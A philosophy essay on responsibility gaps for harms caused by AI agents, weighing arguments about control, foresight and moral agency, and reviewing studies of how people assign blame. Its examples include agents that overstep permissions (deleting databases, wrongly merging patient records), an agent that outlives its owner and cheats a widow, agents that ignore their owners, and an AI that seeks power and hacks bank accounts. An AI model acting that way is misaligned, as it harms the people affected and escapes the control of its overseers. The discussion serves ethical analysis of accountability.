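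Matthias thinks that modern societies can't do without learning machines and must find some way to address the gap. Sparrow instead concludes that armies should not use weapons of this kind, because he thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for each death.

### Danaher on independence

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, applies the same idea to everyday machines such as driverless cars. He uses "autonomous power" to mean how much a machine can do without human control, and in how many environments. A driverless car has much more of it than a landmine, which can only explode. A remotely piloted drone has none, so its operators remain responsible for what it does. Danaher argues that when a machine with enough autonomous power causes harm, the machine lacks the moral capacities needed to be responsible, and its creators aren't responsible "because the robot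 has a sufficient level of independence from them".

This independence comes partly from machine learning, which leads robots to behave in ways that their makers neither intended nor expected. It also comes from how engineers build robots, by combining existing packages of code and connecting the result to other complicated software. Danaher responds to the objection that releasing such a machine is itself reckless. He says that people don't generally take this view of other useful devices that someone later misuses, and that it would be unfair to blame makers for behaviour they couldn't reasonably have expected.

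His argument needs some adjustment before it supports clause (2.1). Danaher is concerned with who deserves criminal punishment, and he thinks this requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A developer who carelessly skipped a routine test might not deserve prison but could still be a fitting target of blame, which is all that accountability requires. So one has to add that nobody was even ordinarily careless. Danaher also leaves open that the makers deserve a little blame, which would be a matter for (2.2). (The "retribution gap" in his title, between people's desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it, bears on clause (1).)

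### The shared argument

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, reconstruct Danaher's argument and find almost identical ones in Matthias and Sparrow. (Köhler also co-wrote the 2017 chapter.) Himmelreich and Köhler treat it as an argument about control and set foresight and intention aside. Matthias and Danaher do not separate control from foresight, but it helps to do so. Let φ be a harm that an AI system caused through an action it selected itself.

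1. A human is a fitting candidate for φ only if they had enough control over whether φ happened. (Control)
2. No human had enough control over whether φ happened, because the system selected the action. (Control)
3. A human is a fitting candidate for φ only if they foresaw φ or could reasonably have foreseen it. (Foresight)
4. No human foresaw φ or could reasonably have foreseen it, because the system's behaviour was unpredictable. (Foresight)
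5. An AI system is a fitting candidate for φ only if it is a moral agent. (Moral agency)
6. The system is not a moral agent. (Moral agency)
7. Nothing else, such as a company considered as a single agent, is a fitting candidate for φ.
8. Therefore, nobody is a fitting candidate for φ, which is clause (2.1).

Premises 1 and 2 together exclude every human, and so do premises 3 and 4. A critic defending a human candidate must therefore find somebody whom neither pair excludes. Developers who foresaw the harm but could do nothing about it would still be excluded, as would an operator who could have prevented a harm that nobody had any reason to expect.

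Premise 7 has the least support. Sparrow doesn't argue that his three candidates are the only ones, and someone also decided to buy the weapon and approved it for use. Those people are human, so premises 2 and 4 have to cover them too. As for companies, Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, penalties for firms alone left the public dissatisfied, and many people wanted individual bankers punished. This may show that people want more than a corporate penalty, but it doesn't show that a company is never a fitting target of blame.

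The lung cancer case suggests a fallback for anyone who doubts premises 2 and 4. Suppose the developers could foresee the harm and had some control over it, but took every reasonable precaution and released the system for good reasons. One can then argue that no human is a fitting candidate because nobody did anything wrong. Of the arguments for (2.1), this is probably the hardest to refute. But the more clearly everyone behaved well, the more the harm looks like an ordinary accident, and the less obvious it is that clause (1) still holds.

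### How well the premises fit today's AI agents

Today's AI agents take a goal in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves, sometimes over many hours. Suppose a dental practice asks one to clear up duplicate patient records overnight. The agent merges the files of two women with the same name and date of birth, and one of them later receives an antibiotic she is allergic to. One company trained the model, another built the records software around it, and the practice manager typed the instruction and went home.

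In some ways premise 2 looks stronger than it did in 2004. No human chose to merge those files, and each company controlled only part of the system, much as Danaher expected. The abstract of *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) reports that people think recent AI has widened the gap, because it can produce bad outcomes that nobody sufficiently controls. The practice could have required the agent to ask before every change, but people tire of approving hundreds of steps. Similarly, Sparrow predicted that fast combat and vulnerable radio links would push armies to let weapons act without human approval. He also noticed that approval may not help much if the human relies on information an AI has already interpreted.

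But Matthias's most distinctive reason for premise 2 applies less well. Developers usually fix the strengths of a model's connections before they release it, so the model that worked overnight at the dental practice was probably the same one its makers had tested. It may keep notes, and it responds to what it finds in the records, but it does not rewrite itself as the lift software did. The practice manager could also have kept a backup, or given the agent permission to list duplicates but not to merge them. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes allocating responsibility partly by this kind of earlier control ("prerequisite control") and partly by who expected to benefit personally. If earlier control counts, it is much harder to argue that no human had enough control.

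Premise 4 has weakened more. No one could have predicted that the agent would confuse these two women, but anyone who has worked in an office knows that merging records can go wrong. AI developers know from their own tests, many of which they publish, that agents sometimes take steps their users would not have wanted. So premise 4 is plausible here only if φ is the exact sequence of events. People don't usually define foresight so narrowly. A driver who speeds past a school can't defend himself by saying that he didn't foresee which child would run out. The premise is more plausible for new kinds of harm, which more capable agents may well produce, since they can find ways to reach a goal that no human has thought of.

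Agents also commonly leave a detailed record of their actions, which makes it easier to investigate a harm afterwards. But the record does little to help the practice manager foresee the harm, because it can be read only after the agent has acted. Oimann and Tollon similarly deny that making systems transparent and tracing every cause and effect could solve the problem. A perfect record might even strengthen the case for (2.1) by showing that everyone had been careful.

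Danaher supported premise 6 partly by observing that chess programs and face recognition software don't work in humanlike ways. That is less persuasive now that AI agents can discuss in detail the moral reasons for and against an action. But discussing morality well doesn't show that a system meets Sparrow's requirement that a responsible machine be able to suffer.

### What each reply must deny

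Oimann and Tollon distinguish three kinds of reply to arguments for responsibility gaps. One is that humans meet the usual conditions for responsibility, which means rejecting premise 2, premise 4 or both, depending on which excludes the proposed candidate. Himmelreich replies this way when he argues that the commander controls the risk, as do Hindriks and Veluwenkamp when they appeal to indirect blame.

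Other philosophers want to change the conditions. Himmelreich and Köhler discuss the view that a person can be responsible for what an AI system does by supervising it or collaborating with it, even without controlling it. Defenders of this view deny premise 1, but they still have to explain why premises 3 and 4 don't exclude the supervisor. Those who think that an AI system can be a moral agent deny premise 6, and those who think that it could be responsible without being one deny premise 5. Anyone who wants to blame the company itself must deny premise 7.

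The remaining reply is that nobody is responsible and the harm was an accident. Someone who takes this view can accept all seven premises and the conclusion that (2.1) is true, but has to reject clause (1) by arguing that it doesn't seem fitting to hold anyone to account.

Oimann and Tollon also observe that the gap theorists they examined all treat responsibility as a fact about a person's capacities and situation, which exists before anyone blames them. They found no one who believed in responsibility gaps and also held the view they attribute to Strawson, that people are responsible because of the practice of holding them responsible. Someone with that view might dispute premises 1, 3 and 5 together by asking whether people's actual practices impose the conditions for blame that these premises set. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer also appeal to everyday rules about accountability, but they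 can accept that control matters. To defeat the causal argument for (2.1), they need to show either that those rules require less control than premise 1 assumes, or that some human had enough control.

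## Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's case that fitting candidates remain

Köhler, Roughley and Sauer divide the arguments for responsibility gaps into causal and epistemic ones. The causal arguments are that technology can involve people in an outcome in ways that everyday rules about accountability don't cover. The epistemic arguments are that technology can leave people knowing too little about what will happen for those rules to work. Premise 2 above (no human had enough control) is causal, and premise 4 (no human could have foreseen the harm) is epistemic.

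The chapter considers causal arguments about nudging, about the use of autonomous agents, and about outcomes with many contributors, where the difficulty is mostly one of degree. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer conclude that causal arguments cannot show that there is a genuine gap in any of these cases. Someone could accept this conclusion and still believe in gaps for other reasons. Their reply to the epistemic arguments is less developed. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) describes page 63 of the chapter as a sketch of an argument similar to the one he gives there, so his paper is the better place to see how the reply works.

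### Nudging

A nudge makes people more likely to choose a particular option by changing how the choice is presented, while leaving the other options open. Suppose a betting website sets the default stake at £50. A customer could change it in two clicks, but he leaves it alone and loses his rent money over an evening. It may seem that nobody quite brought about this loss, because the customer went along with a default he barely noticed and the page's designer never placed a bet.

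Under the everyday rules, both the customer and the designer can still be candidates for blame. If the customer would have changed the stake had the default been £5,000, his choice responded to reasons, and he had the kind of control that Fischer and Ravizza require. He is then a candidate for some blame, though perhaps less than if he had typed in the figure himself. The designer is a candidate too, because she chose the default to make people bet more. People already blame the friend who keeps refilling the glass of someone who has to drive home. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a starker case, in which a scientist releases a deadly toxin on somebody's orders. The person who gave the order is still morally responsible for the deaths. A nudge is much weaker than an order, but both bring something about through another person's choice.

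Now suppose the nudge were so powerful that the customer would have accepted any stake. He would have a good excuse, but the designer would have done something close to hypnotising him and would be more to blame than before. Strengthening the nudge shifts accountability from the customer to the designer but doesn't remove it, so clause (2.1) is false either way.

This reasoning depends on the designer knowing roughly what the default does. The website's software might instead try thousands of layouts, keep whichever earns the most, and settle on one that works mainly on people with a gambling problem. No human would have picked that layout or known whom it would hurt. The case would then no longer be only about nudging, because the software made the choice.

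### When a machine's decision comes in between

In the causal argument about autonomous agents, the machine's own decision separates the human's act from the harm. Everyday rules sometimes treat an intervening decision this way. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer isn't to blame if the customer later stabs someone. But if he leaves the knife within reach of a toddler who then hurts someone, he can't defend himself by pointing to the toddler's decision. The customer's decision protects the shopkeeper because the customer, unlike the toddler, can answer for it.

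A machine that isn't a moral agent is like the toddler, in that the fact that it made the decision doesn't automatically clear the people behind it of responsibility. Sparrow's principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does seems plausible only for agents that can be responsible themselves, and the contract killer shows that it fails even for some of those. But this doesn't yet identify a fitting candidate. The shopkeeper is to blame because he did something careless, and a believer in gaps will want to know what connects the humans to the machine's action in a way that could make them accountable for it.

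In his paper on that connection, Köhler grants that today's AI systems are agents, following philosophers who think that a system has a mental state if something in it plays the right causal role. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, has states that represent the position on the board and a state that works like a goal of winning, and it chooses moves accordingly. That is enough for a minimal kind of agency. Köhler also assumes, without arguing for it, that such systems aren't moral agents. He then looks for a relation between the two kinds of agent that people already understand and that already makes moral agents accountable for what minimal agents do.

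### Nyholm's collaborators

The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed in 2018 that the relation is collaboration. As Köhler reports his view, current AI has "supervised agency", meaning that it pursues a goal according to certain rules while some authority watches over it and can stop it or take control. Nyholm thinks such a system acts together with its supervisors, so one should ask who is responsible when agents act jointly.

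Nyholm compares three cases. In one, a person travels in a self-driving car, supervising it and ready to take over. In another, the car's makers monitor its performance and update it so that it drives as they think it should. In the last, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches, ready to give orders. The adult is clearly the responsible party despite doing very little. He thinks the humans in the car cases are responsible for the same reason.

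Köhler agrees about who is responsible in all three cases but denies that collaboration explains it. Two people who go for a walk together differ from two strangers who happen to be walking side by side, and philosophers generally explain the difference by a shared intention. The account most favourable to Nyholm is Michael Bratman's. Suppose Anna and Ben are walking to the harbour together. On Bratman's account this requires that:

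- Anna intends that they walk to the harbour, and Ben intends it too;
- each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together;
- all this is common knowledge between them.

A self-driving car can do its job without meeting even the first condition. It may aim to reach an address while its passenger intends to use it to get home, without either intending that *they* drive home. So a system can have supervised agency without collaborating with anyone. Other accounts of acting together are worse for Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to each other, which a minimal agent can't have. John Searle treats intentions of the form "we intend" as a basic biological phenomenon, which would exclude computers.

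Nyholm could reply that he has hierarchies in mind, where one party gives the orders, as he has said elsewhere. Köhler considers Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account to such groups. In it, the subordinate intends to adjust its plans to the authority's orders, and the authority intends this too. But both must still share the intention to carry out the activity together, and the car need not have that intention.

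Köhler allowed that an AI system could in principle meet Bratman's conditions, but thought it unlikely for most uses, since people generally want a service from a machine, not a companion in the task. This was more convincing in 2020 than it is now. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to rebuild part of a website. The agent proposes a plan, she crosses out two steps, and the agent adjusts the rest to fit. She leaves the testing to the agent. On the undemanding view of mental states that Köhler grants, this looks quite like two parties fitting their plans together.

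Even so, collaboration is probably not what would make her accountable. The adult in the bank is to blame because he started the robbery and could have stopped it. He would be just as much to blame if the child thought it was a game and did not intend to rob anything.

Collaboration would matter more if it could make people accountable for things beyond their control. When two adults rob a bank and one unexpectedly shoots a guard, many people hold the other partly accountable for the death, although he had no time to intervene. If working with an AI agent were like that, premise 1, which requires control, would be false. But the other robber is accountable largely because he joined a project that was wrong and dangerous from the start. Building a website with an agent's help isn't such a project, and it would be harsh to treat the programmer as the agent's accomplice.

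### Dogs, horses and driverless cars

Köhler proposes instead that people answer for AI systems as they answer for the instruments they use. These instruments can include agents. People use horses for travel, dogs for finding drugs and cats for keeping down mice, and there are familiar norms for using animals in these ways.

Someone who trains and sells police dogs must train them well enough for the work and make sure that a handler can control them. The seller must also warn buyers of the dangers, make sure they know how to handle the dog, and take reasonable steps to check that all this has happened. A handler must know what the dog may do, keep it away from bystanders and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous. If someone neglects one of these duties and a dog bites a child as a result, that person is responsible. Köhler thinks that the makers and users of AI have similar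 but stricter duties, because they have more control over a machine than anyone has over a dog.

Köhler thinks an instrument's agency makes no difference in itself to its user's responsibility. Suppose someone could achieve a goal by using either a dog or a machine that works partly by chance, and each has a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander. Choosing the dog doesn't seem to make them any less responsible for an injury. Köhler holds that if the dog's ability to decide for itself doesn't reduce its user's accountability, neither does an AI system's.

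Köhler needs only the claim that people can use an agent as an instrument and be accountable for how they use it, which is weaker than the claim that AI is a mere tool like a hammer. David Gunkel's *Mind the gap* criticises the "instrumental theory" of technology behind the usual way of assigning responsibility, and argues that autonomous technology and machine learning open gaps in it. Köhler can agree that a driverless car is very different from a hammer, because a horse is too, and people can still be accountable for how they use a horse.

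In the taxi case, the comparison with dogs directs attention to the taxi firm, which uses the car to earn money, and to the developers, who supplied it as fit for that purpose. The passenger is hardly using it in the relevant sense, since nobody expects him to supervise the driving. But using or making an instrument doesn't by itself make someone a fitting target of blame. The firm and the developers are fitting targets only if they neglected some duty or took a risk they shouldn't have. So the comparison shows where to look for a fitting candidate and what they would have to have done, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

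Who has which duties may depend on design choices that have no close parallel with dogs. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes two ways of deciding how much risk an AI agent should take. A "proxy" copies its user's attitude to risk, while an "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that its developers have fixed or tightly limited. Suppose an agent puts a couple's savings into a single volatile share. If it is a proxy for a reckless husband, he is an obvious person to blame, though the developers may also be at fault for letting the agent copy him so faithfully. If the developers gave every customer's agent the same attitude to risk, they are much more to blame. Either way, someone decided how much risk the agent would take, or failed to decide.

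### What if nobody is supervising?

Köhler's argument is explicitly about supervised agents, which is probably its most vulnerable point today. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) objects that the instrumental theory can't apply to autonomous AI systems with no human operator. It warns that deploying such systems throughout the economy could produce a large volume of activity for which no entity is responsible.

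Suppose a man gives an AI agent its own account and tells it to make money by trading antiques online. The agent pays for its own server, so it keeps running after he dies, and three years later it cheats a widow out of a valuable clock. It has no operator by then, but the man could have set an end date or arranged for someone to take over. Similarly, a man who lets a fierce dog loose in a park and walks away is to blame if it bites someone. Nobody can punish the agent's operator now that he is dead, but people can fittingly blame the dead, as they do Nero.

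The case is harder if the agent has meanwhile set up other agents with goals of their own, and one of those does the cheating. Each step takes the harm further from anything the man chose. One can say that he should never have started something that could spread, which is a serious charge if he knew it could. If he had no reason to think so, the comparison with a dog and its handler doesn't help much, and the argument is about what he could have foreseen.

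A more ordinary problem is that agents with supervisors may not defer to them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people around AI agents often treat the owner as responsible, but that the agents don't reliably act as if they were accountable to their owner. It concludes that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and raises the question of whether it should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent.

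The owner of a badly trained dog isn't excused just because it disobeys her, and if she knows that it ignores her, she has all the more reason to keep it on a lead. Part of the difficulty in *Agents of Chaos* is finding out who is accountable. It traces the lack of meaningful accountability partly to missing "verifiable identity" and "reliable authentication", and better ways to check who gave an agent an instruction would help to identify whom to blame. If someone is to blame but nobody can tell who, the case is blurred, in Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's terms, and contains no gap. But *Agents of Chaos* also describes agents triggering one another's behaviour, and it is less clear that a perfect record of who said what to whom would always identify a person at fault.

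### Himmelreich's commander and the blind shot

Himmelreich replies in the drone case that the commander controls the risk of wrongful deaths even without controlling the deaths themselves, which fits the instrument view well. Köhler cites this reply with approval and points out that one can accept it and still hold that responsibility requires control. This matters for the 2017 position because control is part of the everyday conception that Köhler, Roughley and Sauer set out to defend, and it would be awkward for them if they could avoid gaps only by abandoning it.

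Himmelreich still has to show that control over the risk brings accountability for the deaths. Köhler says that someone who uses an indeterministic machine to pursue a goal, and thereby imposes a severe risk on an innocent person, is responsible if the harm occurs. Everyday judgments support him. If a man fires a rifle over a high wall into a street, he can't control whether he hits anyone, and he may well miss. But if he kills a passer-by, people will blame him for the death and not just for firing the rifle.

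However, the man with the rifle had no good reason to fire, and he is blameworthy because he should not have imposed the risk. A commander, by contrast, may have had good evidence that the drone was reliable and a good reason to send it. So Himmelreich has a good reply to the claim that an autonomous machine leaves nobody with the right kind of control, but his reply doesn't establish that the commander is to blame. That depends on how much the commander knew and whether the risk was worth taking, which brings in the epistemic arguments.

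### Knowing that you cannot know

Köhler separates two things that people might mean when they say that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do.

They might mean that its behaviour is impossible to predict. No human can predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than any human, but this doesn't matter because a chess move can't hurt anyone. If a commander sends an armed robot into battle knowing that nobody can predict whether or how it will carry out its task, however, the commander is reckless and is responsible for the outcome. Ignorance is normally an excuse, but here the commander knew that the robot's behaviour was unpredictable and went ahead.

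Or they might mean that a system is reliable but its makers can't completely rule out harm. Köhler replies that this is true of every risky instrument, including a well-trained attack dog. People who know of the risk are often responsible when something goes wrong, depending on how likely and how bad the harm was and whether the makers had done what they should.

The chess program shows that knowingly deploying an unpredictable system isn't enough to make someone accountable. Knowing that there is a risk of harm isn't enough either. Every driver knows that driving sometimes kills people, but on the everyday view that the 2017 chapter relies on, a careful driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes isn't to blame for it. What makes deployment blameworthy is that it exposes people to a risk it was wrong to impose on them. Knowing that a system is unpredictable matters because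 it takes away the excuse of ignorance and is a reason to take more care. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the second point about developers: because they often can't predict exactly what a system will decide, they must think even harder than other designers about what might go wrong.

A risk can also matter much more to a company than to a user. Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage on each task, independently of the others. A user who gives it one task can reasonably ignore this. But if a company's customers give it a million tasks, the chance of serious damage at least once is about 63 per cent, and over ten million tasks it is more than 99.99 per cent. Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because we can't use them to predict which case will go wrong. But the company doesn't need to predict that to foresee with near certainty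 that the agent will seriously harm somebody, so premise 4 is false if φ is that some customer suffers serious damage.

This doesn't yet make the company blameworthy. A vaccine manufacturer can make a similar calculation about severe side effects, and most people think it right to sell the vaccine. The company has to weigh the expected damage against the benefits, and averages may not be all that matters. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* compares two bets on a fair coin. In one you win 10 or lose 1, and in the other you win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but almost anyone would see them as very different. People might reasonably accept an agent that often wastes an hour of someone's time and reject one that very occasionally wipes out a hospital's records, even if the average harm per task were the same. The everyday conception has no formula for this, but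 people have long used it to judge those who took risks they shouldn't have, with explosives and medicines as well as cars.

### A harm of a kind nobody had imagined

Himmelreich and Köhler describe the hardest case in general terms. Developers have built an AI system carefully and tested it diligently, but it makes a decision that causes harm. Nobody intended the harm, and nobody could have foreseen it or the kind of failure that led to it.

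Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a block of flats. After two uneventful years, it finds that running the pumps in a particular rapid rhythm saves energy. The vibration loosens a gas fitting in the building next door, through a physical effect that no engineer had recorded, and the explosion injures a man. Nobody skipped a test. The developers had considered and guarded against burst pipes, freezing flats and high bills.

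On the instrument view, Köhler says, it may be that neither users nor designers are responsible when everyone took due care and either the risk was too low or the outcome was not bad enough. Köhler regards such cases as accidents like those involving other instruments, and says it would be "unfitting" to think that they create a responsibility gap.

Köhler therefore allows that there is sometimes no fitting candidate. In the heating case he would accept clause (2.1) but deny clause (1), that it seems fitting to hold someone to account. He thinks there is a fitting candidate if somebody neglected a duty or took an unacceptable risk, and that otherwise the harm was an accident. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp divide the cases in much the same way. This is a respectable position, but the claim about accidents can't rest on facts about control or foresight, and needs a reason to think that the demand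 for accountability lapses when everyone has behaved well.

The comparison with accidents is also less secure than Köhler's short treatment suggests. Two years later, Himmelreich and Köhler wrote that most people don't see harms caused by AI as resembling pure accidents or acts of nature, because humans design, test, build and deploy these systems and some of them profit from the results. The two papers are strictly consistent, since the later one describes how harms from AI strike people before they do any theorising, while the earlier one is about what people should conclude in a particular kind of case. But if it still seems that somebody should answer for the heating explosion once all the facts are known, a believer in gaps can accept everything Köhler says about instruments and insist that this is the case they had in mind.

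### Do past failures make new ones foreseeable?

The heating case depends on the claim that nobody could have foreseen this kind of failure, which becomes harder to defend as people gain experience with AI agents. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe agents that already work in live infrastructure, clinics and legal processes. These agents delete databases, advise patients and produce legal documents, and their wrong outputs can't simply be taken back. A company that now gives an agent permission to delete its customers' records, with no backup, can hardly claim that losing them was unforeseeable.

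A long record of failures doesn't show that every new one is foreseeable. Everyone knows that teenagers do foolish things, but it doesn't follow that parents could have foreseen that their son would try to ride a cow. If knowing that AI agents sometimes do surprising things were enough foresight for accountability, nobody who deployed an agent could ever fail the epistemic condition.

A better test is whether what people knew gave them a reason to take some precaution that would have prevented the harm. Reports of deleted databases are a reason to restrict an agent's permission to delete things, but not to check for loose gas fittings next door. Some precautions, though, work against failures that nobody has thought of. Backups protect a company's data however an agent damages it. Trying an agent out on a small scale, limiting what it can reach and making it easy to switch off also help.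 So even knowing only that agents go wrong in unexpected ways is a reason to take these precautions, and someone who neglects them can be to blame for a harm whose details nobody could have predicted.

The developers of the heating system might fail this test. If they knew that learning systems tend to find odd ways of saving energy, they could have limited the pumps to the speeds and rhythms of ordinary heating systems. The system might have saved a little less energy, but the explosion wouldn't have happened. Whether they should have done this depends on how common such surprises were when they built the system and how serious the limit's drawbacks would have been.

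This narrows the hardest case but doesn't eliminate it. A developer can take every sensible general precaution and still be unlucky. More capable agents may also find ways round limits that worked on earlier ones, so past failures could be a poor guide to future ones. One could reply that developers know this too, and shouldn't release agents whose abilities they don't understand. That is surely right in some cases, but as a general rule it would rule out much technology that people are glad to have, and would demand far more than the everyday standard of reasonable care.

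### Choosing what "responsibility" and "control" mean

One could say that the man who fires over the wall had control over the passer-by's death, because he controlled the risk and the death came from it. Premise 2 of the argument for a gap would then be false in his case. Or one could say that he lacked control over the death and reject premise 1 instead, on the grounds that accountability for a death doesn't always require control over it. People who agree completely about what he did and how much to blame him could still disagree about which premise to reject.

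Himmelreich and Köhler think much of the debate over gaps is like this. They surveyed the literature and found that both those who believe in gaps and those who don't rely on particular ways of making concepts such as responsibility, agency and control precise. They think these concepts are somewhat indeterminate and can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and they call settling on one a "conceptual choice". One of their examples is whether responsibility presupposes control.

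Himmelreich and Köhler therefore recommend setting aside whether responsibility gaps exist and asking which concept of responsibility people ought to use. This approach, known as conceptual engineering, begins with what the concept is for, which might include settling what people deserve, keeping a kind of moral ledger and giving people incentives. One can then ask whether a concept that avoids gaps would do the most important of these jobs as well as one that allows gaps. Rethinking the concept of responsibility isn't a new idea in the ethics of computing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as one of two broad ways philosophers have responded to the challenges that computers raise. Veluwenkamp also wants to revise concepts, but he wants to replace the concept of a responsibility gap, while Himmelreich and Köhler are concerned with responsibility itself and the concepts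 connected to it.

Is this a departure from the 2017 chapter? In spirit it clearly is. The chapter defends the everyday conceptual scheme as it stands, whereas Himmelreich and Köhler say that conceptual engineering is especially sensible when technology creates problems for which existing concepts "might no longer be ideally suited", and they give the responsibility gap as an example. (Roughley and Sauer had no part in the later paper, so there is no reason to attribute this to them.)

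The two positions are closer on particular cases. Indeterminate concepts can still have clear applications. A man with no hair is bald on any acceptable definition, even if it is unclear exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Any reasonable way of making "control" precise should allow people to blame the man with the rifle, or the commander who sends out an armed robot that nobody can predict. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer can rely on the everyday conception in these cases. The heating explosion is more troublesome for them, because a gap, as they understand it, requires facts about who is accountable. If the everyday conception is indeterminate about the developers, there may be no fact about whether clause (2.1) is true, and the 2017 conditions will not settle the case until somebody makes a choice.

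It would be a mistake to make that choice just because it closes the gap. If people adopted a concept of responsibility on which the makers of an AI system are always accountable for what it does, there would always be someone to blame for the explosion, and companies would have a strong incentive to be careful. But the injured man would be blaming developers who had done everything anyone could reasonably ask of them. Himmelreich and Köhler can take this into account because they include desert among the functions of the concept, and a concept that makes careful people blameworthy serves that function badly, however well it works as an incentive.

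## Whether it is fitting to demand that someone be held to account

Köhler would call the heating explosion an accident, and so deny clause (1) of the 2017 conditions, that it seems fitting to hold some person or persons to account. If he is right, proving that every human behaved well can never establish a responsibility gap, because the facts that clear everyone also remove the demand for blame. Anyone who believes in such gaps has to show that people still demand accountability in these cases and are right to do so.

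### Whom people blame in experiments

An experiment can directly measure only what people feel or say about blame, not whether the blame is fitting. Researchers can, however, ask participants to apply a standard instead of just reacting.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, surveyed 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a version of Sparrow's war crime example. In it, a general has sent out the aircraft that bombs the surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

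People held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, though in Japan the difference from the midpoint was not statistically significant. Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. People also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions. So replacing the human pilot with an AI did not noticeably reduce the responsibility that people assigned overall, but it did shift some of it from the pilot to the general.

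These ratings measure the blame that participants felt. Participants rated causal responsibility separately, so they probably weren't just saying that the aircraft had caused the deaths. But they did not have to say what made the general responsible, or whether he had done anything wrong.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame everybody or nobody. In one study of about 160 people, when the user had ordered the hacking, the user averaged 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user averaged 50 and the AI 74. In a third version, the AI had started to seek power and so chose the goal as well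 as the means. The user still averaged 49.

Two further results bear on how much to trust such ratings. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests, or had run them and ignored the results, people judged that the developer had played a large part in causing the losses. Their view of the AI hardly changed, but they blamed the user less. In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had again only asked for money, yet the user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. It is hard to see how a program's internal structure could make the person using it less blameworthy. Carro and Lagnado measured how much blame people felt, and here that feeling seems to have changed for reasons unrelated to anything the user did.

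An experiment with mock jurors comes closer to measuring whether people find blame fitting. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 Americans three tests of legal fault: whether a party had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Each participant then divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Among those who passed the checks on both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One wrote that the AI deserved the most blame because it had deleted a business's data "without checking with anyone first".

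Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one participant had originally given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI excluded, the victim's share rose to 25 per cent and the company's fell to 30. In 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, the company did not take over all of the AI's share, so the victim, the user or both ended up with more. Often the participant had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. But in 27 per cent of the verdicts, the victim or the user gained more than scaling would explain.

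These participants were applying a standard, though one of legal fault rather than moral blame. The shares also had to add up to 100 per cent, so nobody could answer that the harm was an accident. The experiment is good evidence about how people assign blame when they have to, but not about whether they would otherwise have blamed anyone.

Together, the experiments make it plausible that people usually want to hold someone to account when AI causes harm, and that they often have a human in mind. They don't isolate the case that matters most for clause (1), in which people learn that everyone took proper care. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's experiment was at fault in both versions, and participants in Kneer and Christen's study could reasonably suspect that a general is reckless to let a machine choose whom to bomb. A better test would describe the heating explosion, say convincingly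 that nobody had been careless, and ask whether anyone should still answer for it.

### When survey answers count as evidence

If most people did say yes, what follows would depend on whether *being* responsible or *holding* people responsible comes first, a contrast drawn by Oimann and Tollon.

If capacities such as control determine who is responsible, people's answers to a survey about blame don't make anyone responsible, just as their beliefs about mushrooms don't make a mushroom poisonous. The answers may still be useful, especially if people have learned from experience. But if the practice of holding people responsible is what makes them responsible, a survey is more like a study of how people use a word, since usage helps determine which uses are correct.

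Even if responsibility depends on people's practices, the majority doesn't decide who is responsible. If most people started blaming toddlers, few philosophers would conclude that toddlers had become blameworthy. Those who think responsibility depends on practices usually say that a reaction must also be fitting. Oimann and Tollon give the example of someone who mistakes a long, brown piece of wood in the water for a snake. The fear is understandable, but it isn't fitting, because there is no snake. Blame for an AI system might be similar. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may attribute malicious intentions or recklessness to AI systems that don't have them.

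Appealing to survey results also creates a difficulty for philosophers who ground responsibility in people's practices and deny that there are gaps. Oimann and Tollon point out that these philosophers would have to take seriously the idea of blaming robots, since people apparently do blame them. Philosophers who ground responsibility in capacities can dismiss this reaction more easily, though they still have to explain why it is mistaken.

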